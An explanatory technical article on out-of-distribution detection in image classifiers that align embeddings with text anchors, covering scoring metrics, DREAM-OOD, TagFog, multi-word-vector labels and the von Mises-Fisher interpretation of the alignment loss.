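# Text-aligned latent spaces for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

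## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what does it mean to align images with text?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing when a classifier receives an input that belongs to none of the classes it learned. A classifier trained on a hundred kinds of animal will eventually be given a photograph of a bicycle, or of an animal outside those hundred, and its users need a signal that its answer is worthless. One family of detection methods aligns images with text by training the classifier so that its internal vector for an image points towards a vector that a text model computes from the name or description of the image's class. Proponents claim that this groups images of each known class tightly together, making images of unknown classes easier to tell apart from them.

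The difficulty begins with the way a classifier produces its answer. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j}}$$

These add up to one whatever the image shows. There is no option for "none of these", so the network has to divide all the probability for the bicycle among the animals. One animal often gets most of it, because the exponential turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability. With ten classes, a logit of 5 against nine logits of 0 already yields a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Real photographs can also produce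 high confidence. In an example from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a classifier of animals and vehicles assigned a confidence of 0.99 to a picture of a house number, compared with 1.0 for a picture from a class it knew. Researchers call such confident errors "silent failures", and Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, still use the term for the central weakness of these networks.

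Confidence is still useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that classifiers tend to give unknown images lower confidence than known images they classify correctly. A confidence of 91% means little on its own, but it can warn that an image is unknown if most known images score higher. Much of the later work looks for a score that separates the two groups better.

### Known and unknown classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are usually defined by their labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard test suite for the field, defines an image as in-distribution (ID) if its true class is in the set of classes that defines the classification task, and as OOD if it is not. Image quality does not affect this, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a classifier whose classes include "dog", while a sharp photograph of a wolf is OOD if "wolf" is not in the set.

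Unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones are called near-OOD, and they are harder to detect than far-OOD classes, which are plainly different. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects (apples, bottles) as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far-OOD. The boundary between the two is not firm. Because ImageNet's thousand classes are very diverse, the same researchers sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances with a pre-trained model and obtained three groups, with house numbers in the middle one for CIFAR-10. Near-OOD results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test sets were used.

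### A score and a threshold

Nearly every detector has the same two parts. A scoring function $S$ assigns a number to each image $x$, and a threshold $\lambda$ turns the number into a decision:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

Researchers commonly set $\lambda$ so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images as ID. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* that this requires only ID images, which matters because nobody can collect the unknown OOD images in advance.

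Papers on OOD detection often report two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 |
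| Five OOD images | 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |

With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, so the threshold is the lowest ID score, 0.60. Two of the five OOD images (0.80 and 0.65) also score above it, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 25 ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. The three highest ID images each score higher than all five OOD images, the one at 0.70 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. That makes 22 of 25 pairs, an AUROC of 88%.

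If the lowest-scoring ID image had scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, the threshold would drop to 0.35, four of the five OOD images would pass, and FPR95 would double to 80%. AUROC would fall only from 88% to 80%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC averages over all of them, and one can improve while the other worsens. When Liu and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with their own score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unknown class, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% while AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.89% to 90.96%.

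Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positive class, so their "FPR@95" is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. This is a different quantity from the FPR95 defined above, and the two are not directly comparable across papers. The choice of positive class does not affect AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel note stays the same if one swaps the two classes and reverses the sign of the score.

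### Embeddings, and four scores that use no text

A classifier network splits into two parts. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called the image's embedding. The space in which embeddings lie is the latent space. A final linear layer then turns the embedding into logits. This layer has one weight vector per class, and the class's logit is the dot product of that vector with the embedding, plus a constant.

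Many methods keep only the direction of an embedding. They divide the vector by its own length, so that (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Every vector then has length one and lies on the surface of a sphere around the origin (a circle in this two-dimensional case, a sphere in hundreds of dimensions in practice). The natural measure of likeness on that surface is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

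Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.96. For normalised embeddings, which have length 1, $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so ranking neighbours by smallest ordinary distance or by highest cosine similarity gives the same order.

The usual baselines are four scores that don't use language. Maximum softmax probability, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest class probability. The energy score of Liu and colleagues is $\log \sum_i e^{f_i}$, where the $f_i$ are the logits. It is the negative of the free energy at temperature 1, and is high for familiar images. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures how far an embedding lies from the nearest class mean, giving more weight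 to deviations in directions where the known images vary little. The k-nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues is the negative distance from the normalised embedding to that of the k-th closest training image, so familiar images score high.

The energy score keeps information that softmax discards. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so maximum softmax probability reflects only how far the leading class is ahead, not how strongly the network responds overall. The house number and the known image had confidences of 0.99 and 1.0, but their energy-based scores were 7.11 and 11.19, far enough apart to set a threshold between them. The nearest-neighbour score, unlike the Mahalanobis score, does not assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun and colleagues found with a statistical test that this assumption did not hold for the embeddings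 they examined.

The choice of score may matter less than the feature space in which it is computed, and text alignment is one way to shape that space. On CIFAR-10, with the same network architecture, Sun and colleagues lowered the average FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 29.15% to 11.07% by training with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, instead of the ordinary classification loss. The contrastive network also trained for 500 passes over the data against 100, so the loss may not explain the whole improvement. But in 2025 Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared a much broader range of scores, networks and datasets, and similarly concluded that the learned feature space largely determines how well detection works.

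### From one-hot labels to text anchors

Standard training represents an image's class as a one-hot label, a list of zeros with a single one at the position of the correct class. With three classes, dog is (1, 0, 0), wolf is (0, 1, 0) and truck is (0, 0, 1). Any two of these labels have cosine similarity 0 and are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so they don't encode that a dog is more like a wolf than like a truck. The network may still learn similar embeddings for dogs and wolves, but it has to do so from the pixels. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) argue that one-hot labels leave the meaning of the class names largely unused, and that a detector which relies on vision alone can go wrong when an unknown object looks like a known one.

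A text anchor is a vector that represents a class in place of its position in a list. A text encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, computes the anchor from the class's name or description. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a learned vector for each, and passes these vectors through layers that combine information across tokens. If the encoder has learned from enough ordinary language, the vector for "wolf" should be closer to the one for "dog" than to the one for "truck". How much closer depends on the encoder and on the phrase researchers usually put around the name, such as "this is a photo of a dog".

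It is less obvious that this helps detection. Anchors that reflect the similarity between dogs and wolves give the network accurate information when both are known classes. But if only dog is known, that similarity may well place a wolf photograph close to the dog anchor, and such near-OOD images are the ones a detector most needs to catch. Ming and colleagues built a hard test from pairs like this, with dog among the known classes and wolf among the unknown ones.

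Most text anchors in this literature come from CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. According to Ming and colleagues, it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. In each training step, the encoders process a batch of pairs, and the loss compares every image with every text in the batch. The loss falls when each image has a high cosine similarity with its own text and a low one with the other texts, and when each text is similarly matched to its own image. This training doesn't require a list of classes. Afterwards, a user can embed any set of class names and assign an image to the closest one. The original failure remains, however, because CLIP will match even an irrelevant image to a name on a fixed list. Ming and colleagues give the example of a tree classified as a bird. Detecting that the tree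 doesn't belong to any of the listed classes still requires a score, such as one derived from the image's similarities to the names.

"Aligning images with text" can refer to two procedures. CLIP's training adjusts the image and text encoders together on a large, open-ended collection of captions. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) use a narrower procedure. They freeze CLIP's text encoder, taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and compute one vector per class name. They then train only an image classifier, so that its normalised embeddings point towards the vector of the correct class.

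The difference affects what "unknown" means. For a classifier like theirs, an OOD image shows a class absent from its training labels. CLIP's training data probably included wolves, whatever task it is later used for. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines an image as OOD for CLIP if it belongs to none of the classes the user names.

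Du and colleagues call the text vector of a class its "class token embedding" or "token embedding". The term "text anchor" avoids confusion with two other uses of these words. In work on language models, a token embedding is usually the vector that the network looks up for a single token before any further processing, whereas Du and colleagues mean the text encoder's output for the class name. Vision transformers, a common type of image encoder, also have a "class token" (often written CLS), which is an extra input that passes through the network alongside the pieces of the image. Its final state often serves as a summary of the whole image and is unrelated to the class's name.

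### The test sets

The same few datasets appear in many papers. CIFAR-100 has 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Papers pair it with different sets of unknown images. Du and colleagues use textures, house numbers (SVHN) and three collections made up mostly of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images at far higher resolution. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset, so experiments on it need less compute.

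The most common set of unknowns for ImageNet is the MOS benchmark, which Huang and Li (2021) introduced in *MOS*. It draws on four datasets. From iNaturalist, a database of plant and animal species, they took 10,000 images across 110 plant classes that ImageNet-1k lacks. SUN and Places, two collections of scenes, each contribute 10,000 images from 50 categories, and the SUN categories are nature-related, such as forest and iceberg. Textures contributes all 5,640 of its images of surface patterns. Miyai and colleagues caution that these sets may be easy because they are far in meaning from ImageNet's classes.

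Results on ImageNet-100 do not carry over to ImageNet-1k, even with the same unknown images. Huang and Li trained classifiers on growing subsets of ImageNet and tested them with maximum softmax probability. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000.

OpenOOD v1.5 adds the distinction between near and far. For CIFAR-100, the near group consists of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and the far group of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and Places365. For ImageNet-1k, the near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. The far group keeps iNaturalist and Textures and adds OpenImage-O, a selection from the Open Images collection. Zhang and colleagues ran the four text-free scores on conventionally trained networks, with these AUROCs in percent:

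| Score | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1k, near | ImageNet-1k, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.76 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 79.77 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.39 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 82.40 | 71.10 | 90.18 |

The nearest-neighbour score is the highest in both far columns, but on ImageNet-1k it is 19 points lower on the near group than on the far one, and plain softmax confidence beats it there. The Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance on that near group. The near group is not always harder, though. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence scores 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far one.

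## How is a classifier trained to match text vectors?

Du and colleagues call their method DREAM-OOD, and its first stage is a simple form of this training. With the frozen text anchors in place, each training image goes through five steps:

1. The image encoder turns the image into an embedding with as many numbers as an anchor has.
2. Dividing the embedding by its own length gives $z$, a vector of length 1.
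3. The dot product of $z$ with each of the anchors $a_1, \dots, a_C$ gives one similarity per known class.
4. Dividing every similarity by a number $t$, called the temperature, gives the logits. Du and colleagues use $t = 0.1$.
5. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$.

Written as one formula, the loss for an image is

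$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{a_y \cdot z / t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{a_j \cdot z / t}}$$

Training adjusts the image encoder, a mid-sized convolutional network called ResNet-34, so that the average of this loss over the training images falls.

### An ordinary classifier with a frozen last layer

Softmax followed by a negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, which ordinary image classifiers also use. Their logits have the form $w_j \cdot h + b_j$, where $h$ is the embedding and $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$. Setting $w_j = a_j / t$ and $b_j = 0$, and normalising the embedding, gives exactly the loss above. DREAM-OOD's first stage is therefore a normal classifier whose last layer consists of text vectors that stay fixed during training.

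Ordinary training adjusts the weight vectors and the embeddings together, so the classes can end up in any arrangement that separates them. With frozen anchors, the text encoder determines which classes are neighbours before training starts, and the image encoder has to learn embeddings that fit that arrangement.

*Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also treats the weights of the last layer as one reference vector per class, here for real and AI-generated pictures. It initializes these weights with the text vectors for "a real photo" and "AI generated", then trains them while keeping the image encoder frozen. DREAM-OOD instead keeps the text vectors fixed and trains the image encoder to match them.

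### A worked example

Suppose there are three known classes (dog, wolf and truck) with anchors of length 1. The embedding of a dog photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the dog anchor, 0.2 with the wolf anchor and 0.1 with the truck anchor. At a temperature of 0.1 the logits are 6, 2 and 1, so the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + e^{2} + e^{1}} = \frac{403.4}{403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7} \approx 0.976$$

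The loss is $-\log 0.976$, or about 0.025. Without the division by 0.1, the same cosines would give "dog" a probability of only 0.44.

The temperature is needed because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With 100 classes and a temperature of 1, even a cosine of 1 with the correct anchor and −1 with the 99 others, which is better than any encoder could achieve, would give the correct class a probability of just 7%. The loss would stay high however well the encoder had learned. At a temperature of 0.1, the same cosines would give a probability of almost 100%.

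### Which way the embedding moves

A training step changes the encoder so as to move the embedding against the gradient of the loss. That direction is

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{t}\Big( (1 - p_y)\, a_y - \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\, a_j \Big)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$. The embedding moves towards its own anchor and away from the others, and it moves hardest away from the anchors it currently resembles most. For the dog photograph, the pull towards the dog anchor has a weight of 0.24, and the pushes away from wolf and truck have weights of 0.18 and 0.07. If the cosines for dog and wolf were swapped, so that the photograph looked like a wolf to the network, the pull would have a weight of 9.8. Mistakes therefore drive most of the training, and images that the network already classifies confidently contribute little.

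The second step divides the embedding by its length, so the loss depends only on the embedding's direction. In effect, each training step rotates the embedding around the origin.

The loss can push an embedding past its own anchor. For example, if the anchors of two classes have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, an embedding exactly on its own anchor has logits of 10 and 9, which give the correct class a probability of only 0.73. The loss is lowest when the embedding points along $a_1 - a_2$, the direction from the wrong anchor to the right one. The correct class then has a probability of 0.99, although the embedding's cosine with its own anchor is only 0.22.

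This kind of training makes an image more similar to its own anchor than to the others, but it doesn't guarantee a high similarity. Adding the same vector to every anchor shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss depends only on how the anchors differ. If the anchors are spread evenly around the origin, the loss is lowest when the image's vector lies on its anchor. But anchors built from one prompt template may well have a lot in common.

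### What exactly is the anchor in DREAM-OOD?

The published descriptions of DREAM-OOD leave two details of the anchor open, one of which is its length. The loss normalises the image embedding but not the text vector. Du and colleagues assume centres of length 1 when they interpret the loss as fitting a bell-shaped distribution around each class. But they rescale new vectors to the length of the original text vector before feeding them to the image generator, which suggests that this length was not 1.

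The effect of a temperature of 0.1 depends on the length of the anchors. If every anchor had length 10, every dot product would be ten times larger, and the effective temperature would be 0.01. The logits in the example would be 60, 20 and 10, and the loss on that photograph would be almost zero. Anchors of unequal length would also give some classes larger logits than others at the same angle.

It is also unclear whether the anchor comes from the text encoder's input vectors or from its output. The definition by Du and colleagues points to the output, but their term "token embedding" suggests the input, and the image generation doesn't show which is meant. According to *BOOD* (2025), which reuses the procedure, the new vector replaces the class's token embedding inside the longer text representation of the prompt, which could describe either an input or an output vector. Du's doctoral thesis,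 *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), repeats the definition and the loss in the same words.

The two readings could give different anchors. An input vector represents a single token regardless of the rest of the prompt, so a class such as "great white shark" would have several input vectors, with no obvious way to choose among them. An output vector can reflect the whole name. The choice of reading could therefore affect which classes are neighbours.

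DREAM-OOD cannot show whether alignment by itself improves detection. It uses the aligned encoder to generate artificial outliers, then tests a classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy plus those outliers. Methods that align the tested network itself provide more direct evidence.

### Several word vectors per class

The idea of training image models to match text vectors is older than CLIP. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, credit it to DeViSE, a 2013 model by Frome and colleagues that learned to predict the word embedding of an image's label. A word embedding is a vector for a single word, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. DeViSE was meant for zero-shot learning, which means recognizing classes that have no training images.

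Shalev and colleagues applied the idea to OOD detection, using up to five word embeddings per class. The five came from three embedding methods (skip-gram, GloVe and FastText) trained on different collections of news, encyclopedia and web text. One shared image network feeds five small output branches, each of which learns to predict one of the five vectors for the correct class. The researchers borrowed the idea of redundancy from communication theory, where sending a message in several forms protects it against errors.

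Their loss adds up the cosine distances between predicted and correct vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\big(e^k(y),\, f^k(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $e^k(y)$ is the $k$-th word embedding of the correct class and $f^k(x)$ is the output of the $k$-th branch. Unlike the softmax loss, this loss has no terms for the other classes, so training moves the outputs for a dog photograph towards the embeddings of "dog" without explicitly moving them away from those of "wolf". The loss is lowest when each branch's output equals the corresponding embedding of the correct class. To classify an image, the network picks the class whose embeddings have the smallest total distance from the branch outputs.

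The detector flags an image as OOD if the squared lengths of its predicted vectors add up to less than a threshold. Cosine distance ignores length, so the loss doesn't explicitly encourage longer vectors for known images. Shalev and colleagues justify the rule with their observation that outputs were shorter for misclassified and unknown images than for correctly classified ones, and with earlier face recognition work that linked short vectors to weak predictions. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work. The rule doesn't use the word vectors, so a long output that doesn't point toward any known class would pass as ID.

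They compared their networks with softmax confidence and with an ensemble, a group of separately trained classifiers. These are the FPR95 values in percent:

| Known classes | Unknown images | Softmax confidence | Ensemble | One word vector | Five word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 7.19 | 6.01 | 2.41 | 4.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 50.25 | 46.16 | 26.11 | 22.98 |
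| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58.75 | 56.14 | 48.72 | 45.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 87.88 | 85.92 | 75.79 | 60.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 80.41 | 79.53 | 80.99 | 80.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.21 | 73.57 | 80.82 | 77.03 |

Word vectors clearly helped when the known classes came from CIFAR-10. When the known classes came from CIFAR-100, word vectors helped only on the house-number test set, and on the other two test sets the five-vector network had a lower AUROC than plain softmax confidence.

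Shalev and colleagues attribute the two failures to overlapping content. Their network labelled 56% of the LSUN bedrooms as "bed", a CIFAR-100 class, and both CIFAR collections contain trucks. The overlap is real, but the softmax classifier was tested on the same images, so the overlap better explains why every method did badly on these sets than why word vectors lost their advantage. Word vectors may have strengthened the network's response to familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes, but the experiment doesn't test this.

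The image networks also show little sign of having learned much more about meaning. If they had, their wrong answers should have been closer in meaning to the correct ones. On a measure of word relatedness, the wrong answers on CIFAR-100 scored 0.513 with five word vectors, 0.506 with the ordinary classifier and 0.512 with the ensemble. Accuracy on the known classes fell slightly, from 79.14% to 78.23%.

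The comparison also changed several things at once. The word-vector networks had extra layers, a different loss and a different score, and no run used random vectors in place of the word vectors. Frome and colleagues had already suggested random vectors as labels, but Shalev and colleagues left that to later work. In an ImageNet experiment, Shalev and colleagues also had to drop every class without a ready-made word vector, which left 645 of the 1,000. A text encoder removes this limit because it can process any phrase.

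### Descriptions as anchors

In *TagFog*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced class names with descriptions. They asked ChatGPT to describe each known class and passed the answers through CLIP's frozen text encoder. A description can state visible features that the name only implies. The description of a bee, for example, begins with "insect, black and yellow stripes".

In TagFog, a small projection module converts the image encoder's output into a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as the anchors. The module has two linear layers with a normalisation step and a simple nonlinearity between them. Because the encoder does not have to match the anchors directly, it has some freedom to keep information about an image that has no counterpart in the text.

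Training minimises the sum of three losses:

- The classification loss is ordinary cross-entropy, with one extra class for fake outliers.
- The anchor loss has the same form as DREAM-OOD's, also with a temperature of 0.1. It uses cosine similarity on both sides, so the length of the anchors plays no role.
- The contrastive loss acts on the projected images, with the fake outliers as a class of their own. It doesn't use text.

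To make the fake outliers, Chen and colleagues cut training images into squares and shuffle the squares, using a 4-by-4 grid for CIFAR images and an 8-by-8 grid for ImageNet-100. A shuffled dog photograph still contains fur, an ear and some grass, but not a whole dog. Since the grass appears in both versions, the classifier cannot use the background to distinguish them and has to rely on the object.

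Testing uses neither the anchors nor the projection module, so any benefit from the text must come from what the image encoder learned during training. The default score is ReAct, which caps unusually large values in the encoder's output and then computes an energy score.

The main comparison is with CIDER, an earlier method that also pulls images towards one vector per class but does not take those vectors from text. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a small ResNet-18 network, TagFog's average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images was 10.41%, against 14.64% for CIDER. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 44.33% for TagFog and 58.66% for CIDER. On ImageNet-100, with a larger network, TagFog reached 29.50%, compared with 39.74% for CIDER and 32.63% for DICE, the best of the other methods.

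These averages combine very different results on individual test sets. For CIFAR-10, CIDER had the lower FPR95 on three of the six test sets (house numbers, textures and Places365), and TagFog's better average came from its results on iSUN and two versions of LSUN. For CIFAR-100, TagFog wrongly accepted 66.74% of the texture images, compared with 35.51% for CIDER.

### How much do the anchors contribute?

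Because TagFog also trains on fake outliers, its lead over CIDER says little about text. Chen and colleagues therefore trained versions with every combination of the three additions. The average FPR95 values, in percent, were:

| Additions to ordinary training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.06 | 39.85 |
| Anchor loss | 53.65 | 32.89 |
| Contrastive loss | 54.87 | 35.76 |
| Fake outliers | 48.97 | 37.28 |
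| Fake outliers and anchor loss | 48.59 | 31.95 |
| Fake outliers and contrastive loss | 47.53 | 33.50 |
| Anchor loss and contrastive loss | 48.62 | 32.35 |
| All three | 44.33 | 29.50 |

The anchor loss alone helps by 9.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.0 points on ImageNet-100. On CIFAR-100, the fake outliers help more (14.1 points), and adding the anchor loss to them gains only 0.4 points. A difference that small could be chance, since the table gives no spread across repeated training runs. When the contrastive loss is used with the fake outliers, adding the anchor loss gains 3.2 points.

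The anchor loss does better on ImageNet-100, where it is the most useful single addition. It still adds 5.3 points on top of the fake outliers and 4.0 points on top of both other additions. One possible reason is that shuffled squares imitate unknown images better at CIFAR's tiny resolution than at ImageNet's, but the experiments don't establish this.

The contrastive loss is a useful comparison because it groups images by class without any text. Used alone, it comes within 1.2 points of the anchor loss on CIFAR-100 and within 2.9 points on ImageNet-100. Much of the anchors' benefit may therefore come from grouping the images, regardless of what the anchors mean.

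Chen and colleagues tested the role of meaning more directly by replacing the anchors, either with the plain phrase "a photo of" followed by the class name or with a random vector for each class. Both replacements made detection clearly worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with similar results on ImageNet-100. The random vectors, a control that the 2018 study lacked, still give each class a fixed target, so their poorer result is evidence that the content of the text matters.

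However, the test sets contain mostly far-OOD images: textures, house numbers and scenes, with some plants in the ImageNet-100 tests. These averages therefore provide almost no evidence about near-OOD images, where meaningful anchors are most likely to cause problems.

The training also improved most other scores the authors tried. On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 of softmax confidence fell from 48.03% to 26.57%, and that of the energy score fell from 30.96% to 10.51%. But ViM, a score that combines the embedding with the logits, became slightly worse on CIFAR-100. These figures are for the whole method, including the fake outliers.

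Later work on CLIP also favours descriptions over names. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts listing a class's visual features outperform prompts with only its name, and uses prompts of the form "a photo of a {class}, which has {visual features}".

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) goes further and argues that text vectors of class names are generally unreliable stand-ins for images of the class. Its argument concerns models like CLIP used without further training, so it applies less directly to DREAM-OOD and TagFog, which train the image encoder to match the text vectors.

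### Recent variants

*BOOD* trains its image encoder with DREAM-OOD's loss and frozen anchors, then picks artificial outliers differently. Instead of training an encoder, *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) searches for a vector that makes Stable Diffusion likely to generate a given training image. A penalty keeps the vector close to the label's text vector. The resulting vectors lie in a space that the generator already uses, but each image requires a separate search.

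*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) applies text anchors to LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses. It keeps a trained object detector for self-driving cars fixed and trains a few small layers to convert the detector's features into CLIP's text space. Some training sentences state only an object's class, while others add its position, size and orientation. Two objects of the same class can therefore have different targets, whereas DREAM-OOD gives all dogs the same one. A linear layer worked better for this conversion than a nonlinear module, which the paper tentatively attributes to limited data.

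Kösel and colleagues found that the highest cosine with any class anchor did not separate unknown objects well enough, so they multiplied it by the length of the feature vector. Length had also been useful for detection in the rule of Shalev and colleagues eight years earlier, even though a loss based on cosines ignores it. An older method that trains on artificially resized objects had a better FPR95 than ALOOD with one version of the base detector, but ALOOD had a better AUROC. With another version, ALOOD did clearly better.

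*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) freezes CLIP's image encoder and trains a projection layer after it. It also adjusts the text vectors of some negative labels, which are words far in meaning from every known class. A match with a negative label is evidence that an image is OOD. The table compares this method with those that keep their text vectors fixed.

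| Method | Freezes | Trains | Uses as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalev and colleagues | Word embeddings | Image network and output branches | Up to five word embeddings per class |
| Du and colleagues (DREAM-OOD, first stage) | Text encoder of Stable Diffusion | Image encoder | One text vector per class name |
| *BOOD* (first stage) | Text encoder | Image encoder | One text vector per class name |
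| Chen and colleagues (TagFog) | CLIP text encoder | Image encoder, projection module and classification layer | Text vector of a ChatGPT description |
| Kösel and colleagues (ALOOD) | LiDAR object detector and CLIP text encoder | Small convolutional network and linear layers | Text vector of a sentence about the object |
| *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | CLIP image encoder | Projection layer and text vectors of some negative labels | Text vectors of known classes and negative labels |

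## Why does alignment make the known classes compact?

Du and colleagues give a probabilistic reason to expect tight groups. They argue that their alignment loss fits a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution to each known class. This is a bell-shaped distribution on the surface of a sphere, with a mean direction $\mu_c$ and a concentration parameter $\kappa$. For an embedding $z$ of length 1 with $m$ numbers, its density is

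$$p(z \mid c) = Z_m(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, \mu_c \cdot z}$$

The dot product is the cosine of the angle between the embedding and the mean direction. If $\kappa$ is 0, the density is uniform over the sphere, and as $\kappa$ grows, the probability concentrates around $\mu_c$. The factor $Z_m(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1.

Bayes' rule converts these densities into the probability that a given embedding belongs to class $c$. If all classes are equally common and share the same $\kappa$, the factor $Z_m(\kappa)$ cancels:

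$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, \mu_c \cdot z}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\kappa\, \mu_j \cdot z}}$$

Replacing the mean directions with the text anchors and $\kappa$ with $1/t$ gives the softmax of the alignment loss, so a temperature of 0.1 corresponds to $\kappa = 10$. Du and colleagues conclude that the loss maximises the likelihood of the vMF distributions and "promotes compact clusters on the hypersphere".

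The two formulas for the class probability do match exactly. But the match says very little about how tight the clusters become.

### What a concentration of 10 would look like

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, almost all points on a sphere lie nearly at right angles to any given direction, so keeping samples close to one direction requires a very large $\kappa$. When $\kappa$ is small compared with the number of dimensions $m$, the average cosine between a vMF sample and its mean direction is about $\kappa / m$. In 768 dimensions, $\kappa = 10$ gives an average cosine of about 0.013, which corresponds to an angle of more than 89 degrees. A class with that distribution would cover the sphere almost evenly. An average cosine of 0.8 would need a $\kappa$ near 1,700, or a temperature of about 0.0006. These figures are calculated from the standard formula for the vMF mean, not measured.

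Trained networks produce far tighter classes than that. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, which TagFog was later compared with. CIDER's main loss has the same form, vMF derivation and temperature of 0.1, and it uses 128 dimensions. In 128 dimensions, a vMF distribution with $\kappa = 10$ would have an average cosine of about 0.08. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured angle between embeddings and their class mean was 21.35 degrees, a cosine of 0.93. This fits a $\kappa$ of around 900, roughly ninety times what the temperature implies.

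### Why the loss leaves the tightness open

The loss maximises $P(c \mid z)$, the probability of the class given the embedding. Fitting a distribution to the clusters would instead maximise $p(z \mid c)$, the density of the embeddings given the class. $P(c \mid z)$ can be high even when $p(z \mid c)$ is low, because it depends only on how the correct class compares with the others. Once $P(c \mid z)$ is close to 1, moving the embedding closer to the centre of its class barely reduces the loss.

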